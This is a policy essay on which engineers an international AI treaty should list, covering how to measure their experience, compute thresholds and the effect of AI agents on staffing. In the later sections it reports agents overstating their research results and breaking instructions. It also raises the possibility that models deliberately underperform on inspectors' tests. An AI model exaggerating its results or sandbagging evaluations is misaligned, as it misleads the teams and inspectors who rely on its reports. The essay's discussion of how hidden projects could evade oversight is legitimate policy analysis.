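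The GPT-4.5 training run is a good example. It had several problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated, and the team voted on the likely cause. The correct explanation received the fewest votes: a fault in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a public software library used across the industry. OpenAI's program relied on a part of the function that most users never reach. When an engineer fixed the fault, all the symptoms went away. One speaker recalled that the crashes came only once in every hundred or thousand steps, so a less persistent team might have tolerated them.

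No single cluster had enough computing power for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the training run over several clusters and change how it kept track of the model's state. Deciphr AI quotes staff as saying that machine-learning and systems teams began working together on the design six to nine months before launch. The model's structure affects how much data the chips have to exchange, so neither group could finish its part alone. The project needed hundreds of people and, in one speaker's words, "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

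A hidden project might avoid much of this by staying small. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips that had hardware trouble almost every week. This roughly matches Meta's figures, since at the same failure rate per chip a cluster of 480 would stop about once every four days. The team kept four spare machines, swapped out whichever one had failed and restarted from the last saved copy. Good engineers from an ordinary cloud company could probably do the same. They would find it much harder to run tens of thousands of chips, or a smaller number that a government had scattered across several sites to avoid detection. Training across several sites would require the skills that OpenAI had to develop for GPT-4.5.

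This role overlaps more than any other with the wider technology industry, where many people build large distributed systems. More of the know-how is also moving into software. ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, staff describe a networking system, which OpenAI is making public, that spares researchers from worrying about failed jobs. Such tools help less with unfamiliar hardware, and a hidden project may have to use whatever chips it can get. According to the GPT-4.5 team, failure rates are high when a new generation of chips first comes into use.

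### Data

Data staff collect and filter material, generate artificial examples, and decide how much of each kind to use. Bad choices can be hard to spot. When Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to pick out good programming examples for post-training, the filter at first made performance worse, mainly because it removed the difficult problems. Meta also found that training its largest model on its own answers didn't help, and could do harm, until it ran the generated code to see which answers worked.

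The K2 team calls data pipelines "the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose". Its own pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text. The team chose its pretraining mixture by predicting how each option would perform at full scale rather than picking the winner in small tests, and ended up with more web text as a result. A newcomer who trusted the small tests might have chosen a worse mixture without realising it.

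Much of a data team's daily work is ordinary data engineering, and a hidden project could hire for it without attracting attention. Fewer people know which data will improve a model. That knowledge has probably become more valuable, since one of the GPT-4.5 speakers said that computing power no longer limited OpenAI's best models, and the discussion pointed to data as the new constraint. But a dataset is much easier to copy than the judgement of the team that made it. The K2 corpus would fit on a couple of large hard drives, and a state that downloaded or stole a good dataset could do without many of the people who made it.

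### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, relying largely on examples and on human judgements about which of two answers was better. Post-training now relies much more on reinforcement learning. The K2 team trained five specialised versions of its biggest model, covering search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when not to answer. Each version attempted tasks in a simulated setting, a checking program scored the results, and training reinforced the behaviour that had succeeded. The team then merged the five versions into one model in a few minutes.

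People in this role design the tasks and the programs that check the model's work, and a flaw in either can teach a model to earn high scores without doing the work. They must also notice when training is damaging the model. When the K2 team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and programming. Long training also made the small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, and correcting this took another stage. The team writes that its recipes vary more by model size in post-training than in any other stage. This variation suggests that the work depends on tacit skill, because a newcomer could not count on a published recipe to work on a different model.

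AI developers have shifted heavily towards post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The group thinks this is why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model on many tasks. OpenAI probably could not have scaled the new methods much further then, because it lacked the necessary data and the time and computing power for experiments.

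Pretraining still matters. Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse, with the next generation using more training computation than GPT-4.5. Pretraining accounted for most of the computation used to train the largest K2 model. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear, since the K2 team now introduces examples of AI agents at work in an intermediate phase called mid-training, well before post-training starts.

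A list that covered only pretraining staff would still be out of date, because a hidden project may not need to pretrain anything. It could download a released model and put all its effort into post-training. The largest K2 model is free for anyone to use. It lags in expert-level science, but it beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one test of tool use. An agreement could stop further releases but could not recall models already released. Such a project would need people who know how to build reinforcement-learning tasks, and might not need a pretraining lead.

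Some of the work of training models on simulated tasks is close to ordinary software testing, and subject experts with no AI background can help write the tasks. Public recipes such as *Rufus-Air* and the K2 team's reinforcement-learning code are also helping outsiders catch up. Noticing early that a model is learning the wrong lesson is a rarer skill, but it may become outdated quickly. A person whose experience ended with a project like Llama 3 in 2024 would know little about training on simulated tasks at scale, so a look-back period that suits pretraining staff could be too long for these engineers if development continues.

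### Architecture research

Architecture researchers decide how information passes between a model's layers and which parts of the model are active for each token. A better design can greatly reduce the computation needed. The K2 team's new method lets a model with about 4.7 billion active parameters nearly match one with 32 billion trained on the same data.

A hidden project could often do without researchers who design architectures and copy a published design instead. The K2 team, for example, took the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and used a DeepSeek design for its two largest sparse models, in which only some parts are active at a time. An architecture is also easy to write down, since a few equations and a page of code can describe it. So unpublished designs are valuable secrets, but a list of where their inventors work would do little to stop anyone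 from passing them on.

Researchers who can adapt a design to particular hardware are a partial exception, as the long joint effort on GPT-4.5 suggests. A project with unusual or outdated chips could not simply copy a design made for NVIDIA's newest ones. Few ordinary programmers could do this work, though engineers who write high-performance code for other scientific fields might learn it.

### Evaluation and safety

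Every role described above relies on evaluation staff's results, and a misleading test can misdirect a whole project. For example, if test questions have leaked into the training data, a model that has only memorised the answers will seem capable. The GPT-4.5 team was careful to test its model on text that was not in the training set, and warned that predictions about larger models depend heavily on the choice of measure.

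Evaluation is one of the easier roles to fill. Developers and academics publish many tests, the K2 team has released its evaluation software, and writing a program to run and score tests is fairly ordinary work, though designing a good new test is harder. Safety staff, who look for dangerous abilities and check that a model refuses harmful requests, would matter even less to a project that never intended to release its model.

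Evaluation and safety staff should usually be on a list even if their skills are common. They often know what a model can do before almost anyone else, which makes them good witnesses and puts them among the people inspectors would most like to interview.

### Why pay is a poor measure of scarcity

High pay shows that an employer wants someone, but it is an unreliable measure of how hard that person is to replace. A company may pay for commercial reasons that would not matter to a secret government project, such as a researcher's fame with investors or the chance to weaken a competitor. It may also be paying for secrets, which lose their value once the researcher has passed them on. Much of the reward may be company shares, whose value depends more on the stock market than on the employee. Pay is even less reliable for comparisons between countries, because a Chinese state laboratory can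 offer housing, status or a sense of duty in place of a Californian salary, and can forbid people to leave.

Departures are a little more informative. If a team's leader leaves and the next model still arrives on time, the leader was probably replaceable. But outsiders can rarely tell, because several people may leave at once and a model may be delayed for many reasons.

### Ranking the roles

The ranking below is based on developers' technical accounts, which are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of how many people can do them. It does not account for how much of the work AI agents can now do. Importance has two columns because a hidden project that trains a model from scratch needs different people from one that starts with a released model. In each column, 1 is the highest.

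| Role | Scarcity | Importance, training from scratch | Importance, starting from a released model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | 1 | 1 | 5 | Moderate |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 2 | 3 | 1 | Moderate on importance, low on scarcity |
| Training infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 3 | Fairly high for very large clusters, low for small ones |
| Data | 4 | 4 | 2 | Low |
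| Architecture research | 5 | 6 | 6 | Moderate |
| Evaluation and safety | 6 | 5 | 4 | Fairly high |

Pretraining know-how is the scarcest, mainly because so few organisations can afford the largest runs that there are few places to learn it. Infrastructure and post-training rank close together after that. Infrastructure engineers have more counterparts in other industries, but a project with tens of thousands of chips would fail sooner without them than without good post-training. Data work could belong higher in the ranking, but developers publish so little about it that outsiders can't easily tell whether they are protecting difficult skills or only valuable files.

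Architecture researchers rank low because a hidden project can copy their work, even though very few people could do that work equally well. If an agreement aims to prevent new discoveries, as the MIRI draft does, there is reason to rank them higher.

People within each role also differ a good deal, which the ranking does not show. Most pretraining staff at a large company work on one component and have never had to decide whether a training run should continue. The hardest people to replace are probably those who understand both how models learn and the systems that train them, like whoever thought to check an addition function when most of the team suspected something else. At a large developer, they may well appear under more than one heading on the contributor list.

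## Can experience be measured by having led a frontier-scale run?

Even in the most important engineering roles, only a minority of people have know-how that a hidden project would struggle to replace. An agreement could try to identify them by whether they have led a frontier-scale run, meaning a training run near the largest of its time or one above a fixed number of operations (FLOP). States would first have to agree how large the run must be, how recent it must be, what counts as leading it and which records prove that someone did.

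The main reason to single out large runs is that some lessons are hard to learn from smaller ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a model design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who had trained only small models might reasonably have dropped that design.

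### What counts as leading

Large runs seldom have a single leader. The contributor list in OpenAI's GPT-4 report names more than a dozen leads and vice leads for pretraining alone, including one for throughput and one for uptime and stability. A test that counts all of them covers the whole top layer of the team, but one that counts only the overall lead leaves out the people who kept the machines running. A company could also avoid the rule by giving nobody the title of lead.

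"Leading" a run could be defined by the decisions a person had authority to make, since decisions are harder to disguise than titles. Staff who worked on GPT-4.5 said they almost always launch a run with many problems unresolved, according to Deciphr AI's notes, so someone has to judge whether to wait or go ahead. Later, someone may have to decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier saved copy or change the code. The definition could cover people with authority to make such decisions for the whole run, or for a major part of it such as data or infrastructure. That would exclude an executive who only approved the budget. Post-training would need its own wording because it often consists of many shorter runs.

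Failed runs should count as well. A rule based on published models would miss the people who led them, but someone who spent three months trying to rescue a run before abandoning it may have more to teach a hidden project than someone whose run went smoothly.

An agreement should date the experience from when a person last had this authority. A model's release date is a poor substitute because a pretraining lead may leave the company months earlier. How long the experience should count after that depends, like the length of a look-back period, on whether the field is still changing.

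Contributor lists are weak evidence of any of this, since companies write them largely to share credit, and internal logs would be better. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, including the user, the model, the data and the chip-hours. The log is meant to verify that companies have slowed their capabilities research, but it would also help to show who had run what. In the paper's sample table, for example, a user called "mchen" runs a training program for 96,000 chip-hours. Dean and Larsen expect companies to try to cheat the basic system, and argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

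But the person who submits a job is often not the person who decided to run it. Inspectors would also need launch approvals, meeting notes and messages from the weeks when the run was in trouble. These records are much more sensitive than a list of names, and a company could start keeping fewer of them.

### Counting the computation

Engineers usually estimate the computation for pretraining a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, with this approximation:

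C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the program does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that relate distant parts of a long passage.

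A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the middle model in Meta's Llama 3 family, would therefore need:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and a sixteenth of 10^26. For a sparse model, N is the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

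The result is a reasonable estimate of the computation used in one pretraining run, but a poor measure of what the people who led the run learned. A model twice as large, trained on half as much data, would need the same computation, but engineers would have to split the model across more chips.

The formula also leaves out post-training. In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at each task takes about two operations per parameter per token, before any training on them. If the 70-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trained on all of them, that would add about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 44 per cent of the pretraining total. A developer that reported only pretraining compute could keep a run below the threshold, and the people who led it would not be counted.

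The formula also leaves out failed runs. If a team abandoned its first attempt 60 per cent of the way through and started again, it would use 1.6 times as much computation as the formula gives. Small experiments are even easier to miss. Two hundred of them at 10^22 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP, though none would be close to the frontier on its own, and the person who designed them may understand scaling better than whoever supervised the final run. Experimental work is probably becoming more important. Epoch AI notes that reasoning techniques made training runs much cheaper but did not necessarily reduce the total cost of developing a model, because developers needed more computation for experiments.

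Inspectors could avoid some of these gaps by calculating compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed actually used. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days at 40 per cent of that speed. This total includes failed runs and post-training, provided the inspectors know about all the chips. But it covers a whole cluster, so someone still has to decide which people deserve credit for which part.

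### Where a fixed threshold would fall

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply, and outsiders can check whether a run meets it if the developer publishes the sizes of the model and its dataset. The obvious candidate is 10^26 FLOP, which California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses, but it would exclude the leaders of every run discussed below.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
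|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

Recent figures from Anthropic are stronger evidence that 10^26 is too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training. Another user pointed out in reply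 that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

If experience counted only above 10^26 FLOP, an agreement would miss the leaders of some of the year's most capable models. McCandlish sees the same problem for regulation. Anthropic once called 10^26 a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation went into training Claude, and that AI labs usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. A foreign government that relied on public estimates could therefore accuse a company of leaving out people who had never qualified.

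### Capability without more computation

Anthropic's results also suggest that a pretraining credential would miss much of what makes recent models capable. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from tests with different settings. Still, the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large, and the people responsible for o3's higher score probably worked on reinforcement learning.

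The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability has not sped up to match, and researchers don't agree on why.

Falling costs add to the problem. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

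These are prices for using models, and they partly reflect competition between companies, so a negotiator should not cut a training threshold 13-fold each year to match their fall. That would lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 6 × 10^23 in two years. Cutting it threefold each year, to match the gain in training efficiency that the MIRI draft cites, would lower it to about 10^25. At either rate, a fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

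### A threshold that moves

The alternative is a relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest run. This keeps the list focused on leading developers and avoids renegotiating a number every year, but the parties would have to agree on what "largest" means.

If "frontier-scale" refers to the largest run at the time, anyone who led the GPT-3 training run in 2020 still qualifies, although that run would fail every fixed threshold in the table. If it refers to the largest run today, that person stops qualifying as others train bigger models. The second definition comes closer to measuring who is up to date, but one company could raise the threshold for everyone by training a single enormous model, and the staff of more efficient rivals would be the first to stop qualifying.

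A halt would have the opposite effect. Once the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP was in force, the largest recent run might be just under that figure, so a one-tenth rule would cover people who had led runs of 10^23 FLOP. To avoid this, the rule would have to use the largest run ever declared as its reference point. Even then, the rule would depend on a number that companies prefer not to publish.

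Neither kind of threshold solves the problem that the amount of computation used to train a model is no longer a reliable guide to its capability. For limits on AI development, Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including the finished model's capabilities and the part that AI played in developing it. An experience rule could also combine measures. It might cover people who led a run above 10^25 FLOP, counting post-training, or who led a smaller run whose model came close to the best of its time on agreed tests. The second condition would cover developers who built capable models with less computation, but it would require inspectors to test unreleased models, and a developer could make a model perform badly on purpose.

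### Retraining GPT-4 with ten people

Projects also need less experience as their tools improve. In OpenAI's April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, Alex Paino, who led machine learning for its pretraining, estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. The original had 287 named contributors, though many of them did work other than training. Deciphr AI's notes attribute the change to past experience and better systems.

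Paino gave this quick answer in a company podcast and was talking about people inside OpenAI. They would have its code, data and monitoring tools, and a working cluster that others had built and maintained. They would also know which choices had worked the first time. The same ten people would have a much harder job if they started in an empty building with unfamiliar chips and no files.

Even so, the estimate makes a small hidden project more plausible. A government that had stolen or inherited a leading developer's code would not need to recruit hundreds of engineers, and ten people are much easier to hide. But listing only ten people per company in an agreement might not be enough, because OpenAI may have many staff who could fill those places, and inspectors have no way to know which of them a government would choose.

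The test is also weaker if good tools let people repeat an old run without having led one before, because some of the ten could then be ordinary engineers with the right access. For a project that already has the code, past leadership matters most when something goes wrong or when the team tries to go beyond the earlier model.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A more basic problem is that people sometimes succeed with no relevant experience. The best-known case is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon using only public information.

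*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the three designers, who had all received doctorates in 1964 for experiments in other branches of physics. One had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and another knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. They finished their design in December 1966, after three person-years of mostly part-time work. They could have designed a simpler weapon much sooner, but chose a harder one partly because they found it more appealing.

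It is still uncertain whether the design would have worked. Two Livermore physicists reviewed it using computer codes unavailable to the designers and got results that disagreed with some of the designers' numbers. They thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Government censors have removed most of the rest of their review. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) concluded that there was no evidence of success, and that citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design was unjustified and possibly misleading.

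Documents that the National Security Archive (2025) has since published make success look more likely. Frank, a veteran weapons designer who coordinated the project, told officials in later briefings that it had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. One of the designers remembered Frank saying the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Outsiders still can't check these statements because the calculations behind them remain secret.

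If the design did work, a test based on past leadership would have missed all three physicists who produced it. Replacing it with a test of general ability would not help much. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Even a list limited to that quartile would be very long.

The comparison with AI is weaker for the building stage. The rules let the designers assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they never had to make a part. One appendix estimated that producing the plutonium would require several hundred people. Much of an AI engineer's experience comes from keeping a training run going on actual chips, which is the equivalent of the stage the designers skipped.

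In other ways the experiment was harder than AI development would be. The designers could communicate with the laboratory's experts only in writing, and Frank regretted that they could not defend their ideas before a larger group of colleagues. They also had to wait for the committee to work out the results of hypothetical experiments, whereas an AI team can run its own. But the designers kept underestimating how long the work would take. A hidden AI project staffed by talented beginners would probably make the same mistake, which would give inspectors more time to find the project.

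### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is a closer comparison, because its engineers did build a model. The company was founded in 2023 and had trained V3 by the end of 2024. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Most of DeepSeek's researchers therefore could not have learned their trade inside a frontier company in California.

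This does not prove they were beginners, because published affiliations show where people studied or worked but not whether they had managed a training run. Some may have gained useful experience at other Chinese companies, and DeepSeek had trained smaller models before V3. Its staff seem to have gained their experience in stages, with each run preparing them for a larger one, but none of those runs would have met a threshold of 10^25.

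Having led a large run is good evidence that someone has valuable know-how, but a person who hasn't led one may well have it too. For example, the person who leads a new company's first frontier-scale run may never have led one before.

### Other ways to measure experience

Years in a role are the easiest alternative to verify, because employers have payroll records. A rule might cover anyone who has spent two years in pretraining or post-training at a covered project. It would include many people who spent those years maintaining one component, and miss people who gained expertise more quickly. A company could evade the rule by moving staff between departments every 23 months or employing them through a subsidiary. Counting all the time a person has spent on covered work, regardless of job title or employer, would prevent the simplest version of this evasion.

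Authority over a compute budget is a better sign of trust. Companies don't usually let a beginner use a million chip-hours, and whoever controls that budget has probably run many of the small experiments that a threshold on final runs would miss. But the measure would also include managers who divide chips between teams without knowing much about training. A company could also evade the measure by splitting a large budget among several people, or by having a committee approve every job while an unlisted expert told it what to do. Logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would expose crude budget-splitting, though probably not the unlisted expert.

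Repeated contributions are a useful measure of experience because they are hard to fake in retrospect. Someone credited on three successive models has probably seen several kinds of failure, and a foreign government can check the published contributor lists itself. A state could counter this by having companies stop publishing names or list everyone alphabetically without roles. It could also pad the lists with hundreds of marginal contributors to make the important ones harder to find. The measure would work best for models released before the agreement, when companies had less reason to manipulate the credits.

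Colleagues often know things that no record contains, so inspectors could ask staff in private whom they would call if a run failed and nobody understood why. If several people named the same unlisted person, inspectors would have a strong reason to investigate. Such nominations might have identified the engineer who found the fault in GPT-4.5's training software, even if that engineer had an ordinary job title. But a manager could tell everyone whom to name, and staff might protect a friend or point to a rival. Quiet people and those who work at night would tend to receive fewer nominations than they deserve. A competitor could also use the answers to decide whom to recruit.

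A points score could combine these measures. Suppose a person gets three points for having led a run above 10^25 FLOP, two for controlling a large compute budget, and one for each covered model they have worked on, up to three. The state must list anyone with four or more. A researcher who had controlled a large budget and contributed to two smaller covered models would qualify without having led a large run. Someone who had led a large run would also qualify if they had worked on one other covered model.

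The score would make a single trick less effective, but it would give companies a reason to keep valued people at three points. It would also look more exact than it is, since nobody has tested whether such weights predict who could help a hidden project. States would bargain over the weights partly to protect their own staff. A simpler rule would list anyone who met any one of the first three measures, and use private nominations to check for people the developer had missed. This list would be longer than one based on points, but a company could not get its best engineer off it by changing one number.

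## Who counts when AI agents do much of the engineering?

Tests of experience depend on know-how being in people's heads. That is becoming less true as developers hand work to AI agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. An inexperienced engineer with strong agents may do work that once took an expert. A project that needs fewer engineers also has fewer people who could reveal it. How much a list of frontier personnel should change depends on which parts of the work agents have taken over.

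### Coding has changed more than research

Agents now write most of the code at leading developers. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter, Import AI, that the vast majority of people he met at frontier companies coded entirely through AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by autumn 2025 and three quarters when the article was published, with human developers reviewing the results.

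In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI had automated parts of the company's AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the process as a whole.

The 88 per cent figure is encouraging for anyone relying on witnesses, because it means a person had some part in most changes. It is less informative about know-how, because steering a change could mean anything from typing one sentence to redesigning a training program.

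A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true if AI was responsible for much of the recent progress while progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace no faster.

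The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic gave a small METR team unusual access to its internal data. The team examined performance data, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models.

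Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers, so treaty inspectors should expect similar resistance.

### Where agents still fall short

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. Their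 write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about agents' ability to invent.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed the papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' complete records and found that the agents sometimes broke their instructions. Two questions are a small sample, but the study tests open-ended research, which most tests leave out. As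 the companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, most evaluations use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

Newer models also still fall short of human employees in ordinary office research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Epoch AI's staff study AI trends rather than train frontier models, so this is indirect evidence about AI engineering.

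These failures would matter less to a hidden project than to a leading developer. A government trying to catch up in secret doesn't have to invent a training technique if it can read about one. It mainly needs people or agents to write the software, run known methods and fix what breaks, and agents already do much of that work well. But it could not safely rely on agents to judge whether the results are real. An agent that exaggerates its success could mislead a team of beginners for months, while an experienced researcher may spot the problem.

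### How far agents can replace experience

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much the choice of agent matters by randomly giving participants one of two Claude models and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using the stronger model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A rule that counts only a person's years of experience or past projects would miss this difference. The pilot compared models, not levels of experience, so it can't show whether a beginner with the stronger model would beat an expert with the weaker one.

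The gain inside a leading company may be much larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment estimates how much faster people must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Since better algorithms are only one source of progress, finding them would have to go roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as labour:

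R = L^(1/2) × E^(1/2)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate at which researchers find improvements takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the speedup from agents would not make a list of its staff any shorter. The company has used the extra speed to advance faster, but a hidden project could use it to employ fewer people. If the tenfold figure is right and applies elsewhere, 30 engineers with such agents could do about as much as 300 without them.

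They would first have to get the agents. The staff estimate is for Anthropic's internal models, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's point that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and run them with roughly 10,000 times the computing power that ordinary users have. A hidden project that relied on a foreign company's hosted model would also leave a record with that company. To avoid this, the project would need its own copy of a model and enough chips to run it, which would give hardware inspectors another chance to find it. Its most valuable recruit might then be someone who could bring a copy of an unreleased model, even if they had never trained one.

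### Who would be left to notice a violation

The smaller a secret project is, the less likely it is to leak. Suppose that everyone who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 95 per cent. With 30 people it falls to 26 per cent, and with ten to just under 10 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the real chance of a leak from a small team would probably be lower, because a government can vet and watch ten people more closely than 300.

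Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken personnel checks in this way, but they argue that some people could remain even if AI replaced every engineer. Their examples are the organisation's leaders, staff who build or maintain data centres, and people who oversee deployed AI systems.

Leaders would know the most about a project's purpose, and inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers. But few would volunteer anything, because a government would choose its project leaders most carefully for loyalty and many of them would be responsible for any violation themselves.

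There are more data centre staff, and they are less likely to have a stake in the project. But automation makes their evidence harder to interpret, because thousands of agents writing code also keep chips busy. A technician who sees a hall at full load may not know whether the chips are training a new model or running existing ones.

Overseers who review research agents' work would be the best witnesses of the three groups, because they could see the instructions and experiments and would have a good chance of recognising a forbidden training run. But they are also the easiest to do without. Baker and colleagues think human involvement is especially likely to persist if rules require significant oversight, so an agreement could require a human reviewer for research agents above a certain scale. That would preserve witnesses at declared projects, but a hidden project would ignore the rule.

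Baker and colleagues also suggest, in a footnote, that an agreement could require developers to train all automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone could remove this behaviour or never add it, but that person would then be a potential whistleblower. The safeguard is weak, because one or two trusted people might be enough to remove or omit the behaviour, and models that are already freely available lack this training.

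### Which people to add

A list based on engineering roles should also cover people who direct large numbers of research agents. Suppose an engineer two years out of university sets goals for several hundred agents, decides which of their experiments to continue and combines the successful ones into a training recipe. This engineer may never have led a frontier-scale training run, but would be very useful to a project with good agents and few staff.

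The definition of frontier AI personnel should require authority over both AI agents' research goals and a large amount of computing power. Including everyone who uses AI agents would be much too broad, because it would cover nearly every programmer at a frontier company. States could set the computing requirement at enough to cross the agreement's training threshold within a few months, counting the computation that the agents use for their own work as well as for experiments. Otherwise a developer could run a huge automated research effort made up of small experiments without declaring anyone.

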